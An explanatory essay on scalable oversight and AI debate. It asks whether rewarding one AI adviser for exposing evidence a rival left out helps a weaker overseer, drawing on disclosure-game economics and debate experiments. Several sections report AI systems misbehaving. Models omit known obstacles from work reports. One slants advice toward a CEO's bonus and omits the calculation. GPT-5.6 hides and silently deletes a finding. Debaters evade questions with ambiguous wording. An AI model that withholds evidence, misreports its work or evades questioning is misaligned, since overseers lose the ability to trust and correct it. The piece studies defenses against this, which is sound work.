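# Rewards for exposing evidence that an opposing AI adviser left out

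## What is being rewarded when an adviser exposes a rival's omission?

An adviser earns an exposure reward by showing a decision-maker relevant evidence that an opposing adviser left out. When the advisers are AI models, the reward is usually a score used in training to make the behavior that earned it more common. The idea belongs to scalable oversight, the part of AI safety research on how people or weaker AI models can supervise more capable systems. Human institutions have long offered similar rewards. Software companies pay outsiders who report security flaws, and some governments pay whistleblowers.

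An overseer, who may be a person or a weaker AI model, has a decision to make and cannot investigate the matter alone. Two AI advisers investigate and argue for opposite decisions, much as lawyers do in court. The best-known arrangement of this kind is AI debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018. It is appealing because checking evidence is easier than finding it. Once an adviser presents a log entry or a step of a calculation, the overseer can check it. An omission gives the overseer nothing to check, since a report that mentions no failed tests looks the same whether there were none or a dozen.

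An omission is evidence that an adviser had, or could easily have found, but did not give the overseer. The omitting adviser is the one who left it out, and the exposer is the rival who alleges the omission and may be rewarded for doing so.

### The component and its five tests

Suppose the overseer must decide whether to approve a machine component. Components of this type are equally likely to be sound or defective. A sound one passes each test with probability 6/7 and a defective one with probability 3/7, and test results are independent given the component's condition. This component passed three of its five tests and failed two. The adviser arguing for approval reports the three passes but not the two failures. The other adviser wants the component rejected.

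The arithmetic is easiest in odds because each new result multiplies them. A pass is twice as likely from a sound component (6/7) as from a defective one (3/7), so each pass doubles the odds that the component is sound. A failure is four times as likely from a defective component (4/7) as from a sound one (1/7), so each failure divides those odds by four, cancelling two passes. The overseer starts at even odds, and three passes bring them to 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 to 1, a probability of 8/9.

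| Results the overseer has seen | Odds, sound to defective | Probability that it is sound | Decision if approval needs more than 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 1 | 1/2 | Reject |
| Three passes | 8 to 1 | 8/9 | Approve |
| Three passes, one failure | 2 to 1 | 2/3 | Approve |
| Three passes, two failures | 1 to 2 | 1/3 | Reject |

The figure of 8/9 applies to an overseer who assumes the report is complete; a warier one might infer something from what it leaves out. Under that assumption, the omission leads the overseer to approve a component that should be rejected based on the full record.

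When the exposer produces one failure (the third row of the table), the overseer's confidence falls 22 percentage points, from 8/9 to 2/3, but the decision doesn't change. Only the second failure reverses it, even though either failure could have come first. An exposer who finds just one has therefore told the overseer something true and relevant without changing what happens to the component.

### Why a lie is easier to catch

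The omitting adviser's report makes three true statements about three tests the component passed. The overseer can check each statement and find it correct, and will probably trust the report more afterwards. If the adviser had instead claimed that the component passed all five tests, the rival could quote that claim and the overseer could quickly refute it by checking the test log.

Identifying an omission requires comparing the report with evidence that the overseer has not seen. Someone has to show that the missing result exists, that the adviser had it or could readily have found it, and that it bears on the decision. Proving that a report omits nothing is harder still, because the overseer would have to search everything the adviser might have looked at, which is the work the advisers were meant to save them.

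Theoretical work on debate has encountered a version of this problem. In one well-studied protocol, a debater works through a long computation and states a probability at each step. The opponent can stop the debate and dispute a particular estimate, and the overseer then checks only that estimate. The opponent can therefore challenge only claims that the debater has stated. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, point out that a debater can satisfy such checks, and even bring about the correct verdict, while remaining free to choose which correct claims to present, how to frame them and in what order.

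Their formal result concerns a related problem, in which a debater tilts its estimates by amounts too small to make it lose the debate. These tilts pass the overseer information about an unrelated hidden question, and they add up over many rounds. The result does not cover withheld evidence, but the observation behind it, that checking claims for accuracy does not constrain which claims a debater makes, also applies to omissions.

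### Why AI advisers leave things out

The most mundane explanation is that nothing in their training determined this behavior. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to combine four given numbers to reach a target. A program checked the answer, and the reward depended only on the answer. Across 20 runs of the same training on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the share of puzzles solved ranged from 34% to 49%, while the share of failures that the model admitted ranged from 26% to 90%.

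Random sampling alone was enough to produce that spread. In one test, ten continuations from the midpoint of the same training run differed only in their random sampling, but finished with admission rates from 11% to 88%. This was the widest range in eight such tests.

On average, training had little effect on candour. The 20 runs ended with a mean admission rate of 63%, compared with 68% for the model they started from, and half of them finished above 68%. So rewarding correct answers mostly left disclosure to chance rather than teaching concealment. It did put some pressure against disclosure, because admissions of failure appear only in failed attempts. When training penalises a failed attempt, it makes the admission less likely along with the rest of the text. In a pilot with three pairs of runs, exempting the admission from this penalty raised admissions by an average of 19 percentage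 points. Larger follow-ups did not show that this reliably reduces the variation between runs.

A side experiment by Feng and colleagues is mildly encouraging for anyone who hopes to reward disclosure directly, because it suggests that behaviour drifts when training leaves it open. They taught the model a stock polite phrase with no rule about when to use it, and the phrase's frequency after training ranged from 0% to 90%. When they tied the phrase to an explicit cue in the prompt, the model still followed the rule perfectly at the end of training in 19 of 20 runs. However, most of this evidence comes from small models, and in the larger ones they tried, success at the puzzle also varied more.

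Current commercial models have the problem too. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol in November 2026, and its safety testing found that both were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work" than the earlier GPT-6 Astra (Mowshowitz, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). On most other alignment tests they did about as well as that model. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI gives the example of a missing file that had blocked the work, and says that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions. The models had met these obstacles, and the person reading the report had no independent way to learn of them.

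An adviser that wants to please someone has another reason to be selective. In *Loyalty Capture*, So and Imas (2026) asked eight models whether a fictional company should cut investments that cost money now and pay off later. The chief executive would receive a $250,000 bonus if operating income reached $9.8 million. The evidence about the investments stayed the same, but two sentences in the instructions varied whether the model reported to the chief executive, the board or an outside auditor.

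When the forecast fell just short of the bonus target instead of just clearing it, models reporting to the chief executive proposed cutting an additional 8.1 percentage points of the budget, and models reporting to the auditor an additional 4.3. The difference between the two groups is not statistically significant at the 5% level (p = 0.065), but the 4.2-point difference between the chief executive group and the board and auditor groups combined is (p = 0.027). Three of the eight models showed no significant response to the bonus when reporting to the chief executive, and newer models have since surpassed those in the study.

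So and Imas measured slanted recommendations, not missing evidence, but one trial they reproduce shows how easily a slanted recommendation can leave evidence out. In its working notes, the model calculated that ending a research programme would lift operating income to $9,845,000 and secure the bonus, and it added that the bonus should not be the main consideration. In the rationale it sent to the chief executive, it cited the departure of the lead chemist, pressure on margins and sunk costs, but omitted the bonus calculation. So and Imas caution that this one pair of texts does not establish why the notes and the rationale differ. In a debate, advisers need no subtle cue to slant their advice, because each has a side from the start.

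### Deliberate, unknowing and reasonable omissions

These cases differ in what the model knew, which outsiders can seldom determine. The clearest recent example of deliberate omission comes from a contrived scenario in *GPT-5.6 won’t be Oppenheimer* (Kezin, hronir and Chua, 2026). The researchers told models that they were autonomous research agents who had just made a discovery. In some versions the discovery was dangerous, such as a fast way to factor large numbers, which would break much of today's encryption. The agents had to report their progress, and the researchers warned them that reports often leaked to the military. GPT-5.6 left the dangerous finding out of 93% of its reports. In 57% of episodes it also deleted the result without disclosing the deletion. The apparent motive is sympathetic, but the model is unlikely to have deleted a result through carelessness. Newer models in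 the same scenario rarely deleted the finding, and always said so when they did.

An unknowing omission happens when the adviser overlooks the evidence or fails to see its relevance. In the component example, the adviser might have read only the first page of the test log. Feng and colleagues say they cannot tell whether a silent model missed its error or noticed it and did not express it. Inserting a note that the checker had rejected the answer made admissions no more consistent than inserting a paragraph break alone. At least in that format, ignorance of the failure does not seem to fully explain the silence.

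Any competent adviser would also leave out some evidence, because a report containing all of it would be useless to an overseer with limited time. If the test rig lost power halfway through a sixth test, it is sensible to omit that "failure". But an adviser who wanted to hide a real failure would give the same excuse, so someone has to judge whether the evidence was material, meaning important enough to the decision to count. People have proposed several tests of materiality.

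An overseer can reward an adviser for exposing an omission without determining whether the omission was deliberate. The two failed tests lower the probability that the component is sound to 1/3 whether the omitting adviser hid them or overlooked them. Intent matters if the overseer also wants to punish the omitting adviser, since a heavy penalty for honest oversights would push advisers towards reporting everything.

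### What the payment is for

In a debate, an adviser normally earns a verdict reward when the overseer decides for its side. An adviser earns the separate exposure reward by showing the overseer what the rival left out, and can earn it even if it loses the debate.

In the component example, if the adviser arguing for rejection produces only one failed test, it earns nothing under a verdict reward because the overseer still approves at 2/3. If that adviser can find only one of the two failures, and finding it takes effort, the verdict reward gives it no reason to look. An exposure reward can reward the adviser for that first failure. The verdict reward can also go to an adviser who is persuasive but exposes nothing.

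The reward for the verdict and the reward for exposing an omission can conflict. If the adviser for approval carelessly left out a fourth pass, a rival concerned only with the verdict would never mention it, because it helps the other side. A large enough exposure reward might lead the rival to reveal it anyway.

Exposure rewards come in two main forms. A standing bounty is an offer, announced in advance, to reward the exposer for any material omission it can demonstrate. The exposer has to find the evidence itself, which here is the two missing pages of the log. The other form rewards cross-examination, in which the exposer questions the opposing adviser, or a copy of it, and the overseer sees the answers. The exposer can then start with only a suspicion and ask how many tests there were. If the adviser answers "five", the overseer learns that the report leaves out two results, whereas "three"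 would be an ordinary false statement that can be checked.

Either form gives advisers an incentive to find fault, and an adviser can earn the reward for faults that do not exist. It may allege a spurious omission, claiming that the rival left out evidence that does not exist, such as a third failed test that never took place, or evidence that the rival disclosed. It may overclaim by exaggerating the importance of a real omission, for instance by calling the first failure decisive when the overseer should still approve. Or it may flood the overseer with more objections than anyone can check, such as forty queries about calibration certificates, so that the objection about the two failed tests goes unread.

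## Would opposed advisers expose each other's omissions anyway?

Opposed advisers would often expose each other's omissions without a reward. The adviser who wins if the overseer rejects the component already has a reason to produce the two failed tests, so a bonus for doing so would change nothing. Economists have studied this question since the 1980s with models called disclosure games. In these models, interested parties can withhold evidence but cannot fake it, and a decision-maker draws conclusions from what they show. Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, used such a model to examine the conventional wisdom that competition between the parties brings out all the relevant information. They found that a shrewd and well-informed decision-maker may not need competition to get that information, and that a naive one can still get it if the parties'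 interests are sufficiently opposed. In other cases, competition alone is not generally enough.

### What a sceptical overseer can read into silence

Easterbrook (1996), in *Adversary Inferences*, illustrates the shrewd decision-maker's reasoning with a car salesman who never lies. The salesman says that a car gets at least 35 miles to the gallon. A sceptical buyer concludes that it gets exactly 35, because if it got 36, the salesman would have said so. The salesman doesn't mention the bumpers, so the buyer assumes that they are as weak as the law allows. The buyer learns everything that matters by assuming the worst about whatever the salesman leaves out, and doesn't need a second salesman to point out the omissions.

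The same reasoning applies to the component if the overseer knows that there were five tests and that the adviser has the full log. An adviser with five passes would report five, so a report of four means one failure, and a report of three means two. The overseer puts the odds at 1 to 2 and rejects the component, as it would have done if it had seen the log. Economists call this unravelling. The adviser with the best evidence discloses it to stand apart from the rest. The adviser with the next-best evidence then has the same reason to disclose, and so on, until the overseer can conclude that an adviser who stays silent has the worst evidence.

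Easterbrook, a US appeals court judge, lists the conditions this requires. The listener must be able to verify statements, and false ones must carry a penalty. The listener must also know which way the speaker leans, which facts matter and which ones the speaker has, and must be able to decide correctly once it has them all. Easterbrook thinks courtrooms meet none of these conditions.

The condition about which facts the speaker has is probably the hardest for AI advisers to meet. Suppose the test log has two pages, with the three passes on the first and the two failures on the second. The overseer knows that the second page exists but thinks there is only a 1/2 chance that the adviser read it. An adviser who had read it would have reported any pass on it, so an adviser who doesn't mention the page either didn't read it or found two failures there. A sound component fails both tests with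 probability 1/49 and a defective one with probability 16/49. The probability of silence is then 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/49 for a sound component and 1/2 + 1/2 × 16/49 for a defective one, a ratio of 50 to 65.

The odds that the component is sound therefore fall only from 8 to 1 to about 6.2 to 1. The overseer reasons correctly but ends up 86% confident that the component is sound and approves it, although the full record would put that probability at 33%. The adviser's silence would justify rejection only if the overseer were nearly 98% sure that the adviser had read the second page. An overseer will seldom be that sure, since even Feng and colleagues could not tell what their own silent models had noticed.

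### How a rival rescues a trusting overseer

Now suppose the overseer takes every report at face value, as the overseer who arrived at 8/9 did. *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011) states the relevant result of Milgrom and Roberts: full revelation is the only equilibrium if, in every possible state of the world, some adviser wants that state known.

Suppose the overseer is about to make a decision that the full record would not support. If the two advisers want opposite decisions, one of them would benefit from the overseer seeing the full record. That adviser has the record and loses nothing by showing it, and the overseer can check it. So the adviser shows it, and the overseer doesn't make the mistaken decision. Here the adviser arguing for rejection shows both failures, and the overseer rejects without having to consider why the first adviser stopped at three passes.

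If the advisers' rewards depend only on the verdict, the argument implies that omissions won't change the decision, but the record may still be incomplete because a single failure that wouldn't change the verdict can stay hidden. The rival would mention even that failure if its reward rose and fell with the overseer's probability, as much of the later theory assumes.

Each step of the argument also rests on an assumption that can fail:

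- **The rival has the evidence.** If neither adviser has read the second page of the log, nobody can produce it. Easterbrook observes that opposing lawyers do not know what the other side knows, so they cannot tell what to point out as missing.
- **The overseer can check it.** A test log settles what happened in a test, but many disputes have no such record. Easterbrook's examples include what a witness saw on a particular evening. There, a second speaker may introduce bogus evidence against a first who told the truth.
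- **Showing it is free.** An adviser who must spend effort or give up a trade secret to prove a point will sometimes let it go.
- **Some adviser wants it known.** Two advisers can be opposed over approval and rejection and still agree that the overseer should not learn, say, that the test rig was out of calibration, since that might lead it to discard all their evidence and order new tests.

The requirement that the overseer can check evidence may be less strict than it looks. *Robust Inference in Communication Games with Partial Provability* (Lipman and Seppi, 1995) studies advisers who speak in turn and can prove only some of what they say. It finds that a decision-maker who knows only that the speakers have conflicting preferences can reach full and correct conclusions with "surprisingly little provability".

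Opposed advisers can even lead a naive overseer to the right answer without exposing each other's omissions. *Strategic behavior at trial* (Botelho, 2001) describes a model by Froeb and Kobayashi in which a plaintiff and a defendant each flip the same biased coin, at a fixed cost per flip, and show a jury only the flips that help them. The jury treats these flips as a random sample but still estimates the coin's bias correctly.

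The omissions can cancel out because the side that the truth favours needs fewer flips, on average, to get a helpful one. Suppose the plaintiff shows the jury only heads and the defendant shows only tails. If heads come up with probability p and each flip costs c, a head costs the plaintiff c/p on average and a tail costs the defendant c/(1 − p). With h heads and t tails on show, the jury's estimate of p is h/(h + t). One more head raises it by about t/(h + t)², and one more tail lowers it by about h/(h + t)². If the two sides have equal stakes, each stops when the gain from another helpful flip equals its average cost. Dividing one condition by the other gives h/t = p/(1 − p), so the jury's estimate is exactly p even though each side has hidden all its unfavourable flips.

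The cancellation depends on the sides being evenly matched. If the coin is fair but the defendant's flips cost twice as much as the other side's, the same calculation shows the jury two heads for every tail, and it estimates 2/3 instead of 1/2. Froeb and Kobayashi found that the result still holds when the jury starts out biased towards one side. Botelho reports that Farmer and Pecorino later modelled that bias with different mathematics and found that competition could make it worse.

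### When showing evidence has a cost

Kartik, Lee and Suen (2026), in *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs*, study how adding a second adviser changes the first one's candour. In their model each adviser has evidence with some probability, independently of the other. An adviser with evidence can show it or pretend to have none, and an adviser without evidence cannot prove that it has none. Each adviser's payoff changes in proportion to the overseer's final probability. If the advisers are opposed, a higher probability raises one's payoff and lowers the other's. Showing evidence may have a cost, such as the work of preparing it, and so may hiding it, such as a fine if it comes to light. The results depend on the difference between these two costs.

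If there are no costs on either side, each adviser discloses exactly what it would have disclosed alone. The overseer is better off only because it hears two reports instead of one.

Costs change this because they can make what the overseer infers from an adviser's silence differ from what the adviser knows. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating* explains the next step using two people, Anne and Bob. If Anne thinks an event is less likely than Bob does, she expects new evidence to lower Bob's estimate on average, and more informative evidence to lower it further.

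Suppose an adviser arguing for approval has evidence that is only just worth showing. If disclosure has a downside for the adviser, showing the evidence is worthwhile only if it is better than what the overseer would infer from silence. The adviser therefore believes that its silence would leave the overseer too pessimistic, and it expects the other adviser's report to correct part of that. This holds even if the other adviser is an opponent, because the overseer becomes more optimistic when an opponent shows nothing damaging. Silence therefore hurts the adviser's case less than it would if there were no other adviser, and the adviser chooses it more often.

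Suppose an adviser loses something by hiding evidence. If it would do equally well by hiding or disclosing its evidence, that evidence must be slightly worse for its side than what the overseer would infer from silence. The adviser expects the other adviser's report to lower the overseer's estimate towards the truth. It therefore gains less from hiding the evidence than it would if it were the only adviser, so it discloses more.

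Kartik and colleagues give a numerical example in which adding an opposed adviser leaves the overseer worse off. The two states are equally likely, and each adviser has evidence with probability 0.8. The evidence is conclusive 30% of the time and otherwise moves the probability to 0.7 or 0.3. Disclosing evidence lowers an adviser's utility by 0.36, on a scale where moving the overseer from 0 to 1 is worth 1. These parameters imply the following choice for an adviser who argues for approval and holds the 0.7 evidence.

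| | Adviser alone | Facing an opponent who discloses as readily |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer's expected probability if the adviser discloses | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Overseer's expected probability if it stays silent | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| Gain from disclosing | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| Cost of disclosing | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Better choice | Disclose | Stay silent |

The opponent faces the same choice in reverse. In the only equilibrium, both advisers withhold their moderate evidence and show only conclusive proof. Kartik and colleagues measure the overseer's loss by the squared distance between its estimate and the truth. The average loss is 0.1864 with one adviser and 0.19 with two, compared with 0.25 for an overseer with no evidence. The second adviser therefore increases the loss by about 2%, which refutes the idea that an opposed adviser can only help. But the example was constructed to show that harm is possible,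 so it is no reason to avoid second advisers in general.

Cutting the disclosure cost slightly, from 0.38 to 0.36, can also hurt the overseer, because at 0.38 there is an equilibrium in which it does as well with two advisers as with one. If an exposure reward works like a subsidy for disclosure, a reward that covers only part of the cost could backfire in the same way. A reward that more than covered the cost, or a penalty on the adviser who hid the evidence, would lead each adviser to disclose more because the other does. Applying the model to exposure rewards stretches it somewhat, since its costs are for disclosing any evidence, not only evidence that a rival left out.

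AI advisers will often search the same files, but in the main model, each adviser has its own independent evidence. Kartik and colleagues also consider the opposite extreme, in which there is a single piece of evidence that each adviser may or may not have found, and disclosing it carries no direct penalty. In that case, two opposed advisers each disclose strictly less than they would alone, and some overseers would do better with either adviser alone.

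This can happen with the two-page log. Suppose each adviser has an even chance of having read the second page. If the adviser for rejection has read it, it reports the failures and exposes the omission. If it has not, neither adviser mentions the page, and the overseer has to interpret both silences. The approving adviser's silence suggests failures, but the other's suggests passes, since that adviser would have reported any failures it had seen. Given both silences, the overseer puts the component at 90%, compared with 86% when the approving adviser was alone, so a rival that has not read the page makes the omission safer. Milgrom and Roberts avoid this problem by assuming that both advisers have the evidence.

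### What the rival can reach

Gentzkow and Kamenica illustrate the importance of access with an example of two drug companies. Each company's drug has a 20% chance of working well for a given patient, and each company decides whether to let patients find out if its own drug works for them. Half the patients always buy whichever drug looks better. The other half buy a drug only if it has more than a 50% chance of working well for them, so they buy nothing without information.

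If neither company reveals anything, each sells to 25% of all patients. If both reveal, each sells to 34%. If only one reveals, its share falls to 20% and its rival's rises to 40%, because four out of five of the patients who always buy learn that the revealing company's drug will not work well for them and switch. Each company therefore does better by revealing nothing, whatever the other does, so patients learn nothing. If the two companies colluded, both would reveal everything to patients.

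If each company can also publish results about the other's drug, each wants to do so, and full revelation becomes an equilibrium. Gentzkow and Kamenica show more generally that competition is sure not to reduce information, whatever the advisers want, only if any one adviser could reveal as much as all of them together. An adviser who can report only on its own side's evidence does not meet that condition, however hostile it is to the other side. This is a reason to give both AI advisers the same logs and tools before offering either a bonus.

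Their result assumes that producing information takes no resources, that the advisers move at the same time, and that no adviser can hide another's evidence among useless messages. If the advisers speak in turn, each may keep quiet because speaking could prompt the other to reveal something worse.

The possibility of exposure also affects what an adviser does before there is anything to disclose. *Disclosure and Choice* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2014) studies an agent who picks a project, may later obtain proof of how it turned out, and cares what an observer believes in the meantime. In one example, a safe project yields 4 for certain and a gamble yields 0 or 6 with equal probability, for an average of 3. If the observer expects the safe project, the agent can secretly take the gamble, show a 6 and hide a 0. If the agent obtains proof with probability q₁, the observer's average belief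 is then 4 + q₁, so the agent does better by gambling. The observer anticipates this, and when q₁ is no more than 1/2, the agent always gambles and the observer's average belief is 3, which is worse for the agent than the 4 it would get if it could commit to the safe project.

A challenger who wants the observer to think badly of the project would reveal the 0. If the challenger obtains proof with probability q₂, the average belief from gambling becomes 4 + q₁ − 2q₂, and the temptation to gamble disappears once q₂ is at least half of q₁. In their general model, Ben-Porath and colleagues find that the agent takes too much risk when it has better access to evidence than the challenger, too little when the challenger has better access, and the efficient amount when their access is equal. The model has no exposure reward, but it suggests that a very effective one could have a drawback. If the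 exposer becomes much better informed than the adviser it is watching, the adviser may recommend whatever is least likely to embarrass it.

### Debates over a text the judge cannot see

Researchers have tested debate on questions about a passage that the debaters can read but the judge cannot, so an obvious way to mislead the judge is to leave out the relevant part. In an early study, *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) had people who knew a long text write one argument for the correct answer to a multiple-choice question and one for a wrong answer. Judges who had not read the full text did no better with the arguments than without them.

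In a single round, neither side can point out what the other left out, so Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) added a round of counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*. Judges' accuracy was again similar whether or not they saw the arguments, which suggests that the chance to reply was not enough to help them, at least in exchanges this short.

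Longer debates did better. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael and colleagues (2023) hired experienced human debaters, some from New York University's debate team, who could quote from the hidden passage as they argued. They compared debate with "consultancy", in which a single adviser argues for one answer, which is wrong half the time. Judges were right 84% of the time with debate and 74% with consultancy. With more skilled debaters, debate became more accurate and consultancy less accurate. This is what one would expect if skill at selecting evidence helps the overseer only when somebody else can respond.

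Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) note in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* that many of the judges' mistakes under consultancy, where they had a single human adviser, arose because the adviser had obscured the relevant evidence. A debater arguing for the other answer wants the judge to see that evidence and can quote it. The debaters in this experiment received no separate payment for exposing omissions.

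Later experiments replaced the human debaters with language models. Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debates between stronger models raised the accuracy of weaker AI judges from 48% without help to 76%, and that of human judges from 60% to 88%. Selecting for more persuasive debaters improved the judges' accuracy further. Arnesen and colleagues (2024) trained models to win debates against copies of themselves and found that this made judges more accurate. They found no such gain from training a single adviser to persuade. This is the best evidence here for the verdict reward, because the training rewarded only winning.

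These experiments nearly satisfy Milgrom and Roberts's assumptions, so it is unsurprising that competition works well in them. Both debaters have the whole passage, it is short enough to search thoroughly, quoting it takes almost no effort, and exactly one of two answers is right. An adviser working through a company's records would have a harder search, and the overseer might not know which records exist. The experiments also mainly measured whether judges chose the right answer, which can improve because a debater exposed an omission or merely because the judge saw more of the text.

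In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) gave the debaters no hidden text to quote from. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of questions about little-known scientific and technological developments, in three turns of up to 100 words each. The debaters knew more than the judges, and without quotes a judge could not easily check what they said. The researchers recruited roughly equal numbers of people who began with correct beliefs about the general topic and people who began with mistaken ones.

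Human judges improved from 41.3% correct before a debate to 57.6% after it (p = 0.028). With a single adviser, they went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance. The improvement after debate is encouraging because debaters have much less to work with in this setting, but 57.6% is still a low score on a question with two possible answers.

AI judges gave mixed results. When the researchers left the judges' prior beliefs alone, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% after debate, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that just missed statistical significance (p = 0.068). The small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Some of these judges were already right most of the time, so they had less to gain than the humans, and newer models would probably judge better. But Gemma's drop is a problem for the theory's account of the naive overseer.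 A rival's evidence can correct an overseer who is naive about the advisers' motives, provided that the overseer judges correctly once it has heard everything. An overseer that cannot weigh the two arguments gains nothing from hearing both, and rewarding the advisers for exposing more would not fix that.

Carro and colleagues also review experiments in which the judge can see everything the debaters see. In these experiments, debate does not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone, which suggests that much of its benefit comes from showing the judge evidence it would otherwise lack.

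### Where the verdict reward runs out

A reward based on the verdict motivates some searching, but it most often falls short because searching takes effort. In work by Dewatripont and Tirole, summarised by Gentzkow and Kamenica, an employer cannot observe how hard advisers look for evidence and can pay them only according to the decision. Hiring two advocates for opposite sides is then better than hiring one neutral investigator, because the pair either finds more or costs less. *Opinions as Incentives* (Che and Kartik, 2009) found that the more a single adviser disagrees with the decision-maker, the harder it searches and the less it reveals of what it finds. An opposed pair can supply the effort, and each has reason to reveal what the other hides.

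But a reward for winning the verdict gives an adviser reason to search only to the extent that the search might change the verdict. Suppose the same overseer has seen three passes and takes them at face value, and neither adviser has read the second page of the log. Given a probability of 8/9 that the component is sound, the chance that both remaining tests failed is 8/9 × 1/49 + 1/9 × 16/49, or 5.4%. The overseer would reject the component only if both failed. If winning is worth $100 to the rival, reading the page is therefore worth at most $5.44. If the page costs $10 to obtain and interpret, the rival will leave it unread, even though an adviser could easily have found it.

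There is also a 27% chance that the page holds exactly one failure. With four passes and one failure, the component stands at 80%, and the overseer approves it whether or not it learns of the failure. The overseer might still want to know, because an owner who knew of the failure might inspect the component more often or keep a spare. Only a separate exposure reward would give the rival an incentive to find the failure.

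Advisers whose interests are only partly opposed may also leave out the same evidence. Suppose the overseer can approve the component, reject it or send it for independent testing, and neither adviser earns anything if the overseer chooses testing. Both advisers may know that the rig was out of calibration, and neither will say so because that could lead the overseer to order tests. Making them compete harder over approval would not help, because both want to avoid the tests. An exposure reward could lead one of them to disclose the fault if it were worth more to that adviser than the verdict reward it put at risk. That is most likely for the adviser who expects to lose.

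## How does cross-examination bring out what was left out?

If the exposer asks how many tests the component went through, the adviser can admit to five, lie or refuse to answer. The exposer can act on any of these responses by demanding the missing results, producing the log or asking the overseer to obtain it.

Cross-examination weakens Easterbrook's objection that opposing lawyers don't know what to point out as missing, because the exposer can ask questions without having read the log. But the questions need checkable answers, such as the number of tests. If the exposer asks "Did you leave out anything important?", the adviser can say "no", which is only an opinion about importance.

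An answer of "five" may not be enough to show what the two missing results are. If the overseer believes the adviser has read all five, it can infer that the missing two are failures. If the adviser says it read only the first page, the two results are still unknown, and somebody has to fetch the second page. That excuse may also be false, but the overseer can check it if the adviser's software keeps a record of the files it opened.

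A refusal to answer is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose the overseer knows that the adviser has read the whole log. Every adviser who found two failures on the second page refuses to answer, and so does one in ten of the others, perhaps because training made them cautious about sharing test data. The probability of a refusal is then 58/490 if the component is sound and 193/490 if it is defective. After a refusal, the odds that the component is sound fall from 8 to 1 to about 2.4 to 1, or 71%, and the overseer still approves it. The overseer would do better to treat the refusal as a reason to get the log, or to rule that an adviser who refuses loses the point.

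### Questioning a copy that has not seen the rest of the debate

Simply allowing questions during a debate did not work well when researchers tried it with people. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe experiments at OpenAI in late 2019 on short but tricky physics problems. One debater defended the right answer and the other defended a worse one, before a judge who did not know the physics. The researchers wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes. In free-form debates, dishonest debaters ignored questions, pretended not to understand them or responded with new ones, and judges lost track of what remained unanswered. Even capable, motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate did not reliably reach the right answer.

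The researchers then made debates narrow down, round by round, to one small disputed claim. Dishonest debaters responded by using ambiguous words and choosing whichever meaning protected the part under attack. In one example, a debater claims that there are five primes up to 10, when there are four (2, 3, 5 and 7). It could support this by saying that there are three primes up to 5 and two "between 5 and 10". If the rival disputes the claim about two primes, the debater can say that "between" includes 5. If the rival objects that the total counts 5 twice, the debater can say that "between" excludes it.

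Barnes and colleagues therefore let the rival question a copy of the debater, taken from the moment just after it made the claim. The copy doesn't know which part the rival will attack, so it cannot choose whichever meaning would avoid the attack. In their example, the rival asked the copy to write "between 5 and 10" in mathematical signs. The copy answered that it meant more than 5 and at most 10, which made the claim of two primes false. The other meaning would have revealed the double counting. The question and answer are limited to 200 characters each, and the exchange takes place outside the main debate, so the judge spends time on it only if the rival quotes it.

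An ambiguous word can hide an omission in the same way. Suppose the adviser wrote that the component "passed its tests". When the exposer produces the two failures, the adviser replies that it meant the load tests and the failures were in vibration tests. A copy of the adviser from before the accusation has no reason to prefer that reading. If the copy says that "its tests" means all of them, the statement was false. If it says that the phrase means only the load tests, the exposer can ask why the report did not mention the vibration tests.

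The rules allow the rival to ask the same question about ten times and choose which answer to show. This helps the rival catch an evasive adviser, because if each copy independently admits to the failures one time in five, ten attempts produce at least one admission 89% of the time. But the rival can also use it to make an honest adviser look bad. If each copy independently makes a careless mistake one time in twenty, ten attempts produce at least one mistake 40% of the time. The overseer should see all ten answers, because it cannot tell these cases apart from the chosen answer alone.

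Copying a language model is easy, but human debaters can't be copied, so Barnes and colleagues proposed teams of two, with one member of each team waiting outside. If a debater suspects that their opponent has changed an answer to suit the debate, the opponent's partner comes in, reads the debate only up to the relevant point and answers the same question. The challenger's partner then reads the whole debate and both answers, and guesses which answer came from the opponent's partner. If the guess is correct, the challenger's team wins the debate.

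The researchers had not tested this version, and a reader commenting on the post found several ways to abuse it. A blind guess is right half the time, so a debater who expects to lose should challenge whether or not the opponent has changed anything. A challenge also lets the challenger's partner read the debate and work out what the challenger wants. If the rules permit only one examination, a dishonest team might use it early to deny it to the honest team. Another comment suggested asking a yes-or-no question and awarding the debate to the challenger if the two partners disagree, but a challenger could then ask something so obscure that two honest partners would answer differently.

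With language models, the leak can be avoided because the copy doesn't have to return to the debate. Barnes and colleagues raise other concerns that apply to models. A debater benefits from being unpredictable to its rival while staying consistent with its own copies. Because the rival may be a copy of the same model, they suspect that the game has no stable solution. They also expect that any strategy that defeats cross-examination will probably involve evasion. In response, they argue that a debater who wouldn't commit to a claim under questioning shouldn't be able to rely on it later, because the rival can show the judge the evasive answer.

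The timing of questions also matters. A 2026 forum post, *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety*, discusses AI critics that learned to hold back their most valuable criticism until the last turn, when nobody could answer it. If an exposer held back a failed test this way, the adviser couldn't explain that the rig had lost power. American policy debate has a three-minute cross-examination after each opening speech and forbids new arguments in closing speeches. One researcher who replied to the post suggested letting either debater give up some of its reward in exchange for another round. Others doubted that human debate formats would work well for AI, since competitive debaters have learned to game those too, for example by speaking extremely fast.

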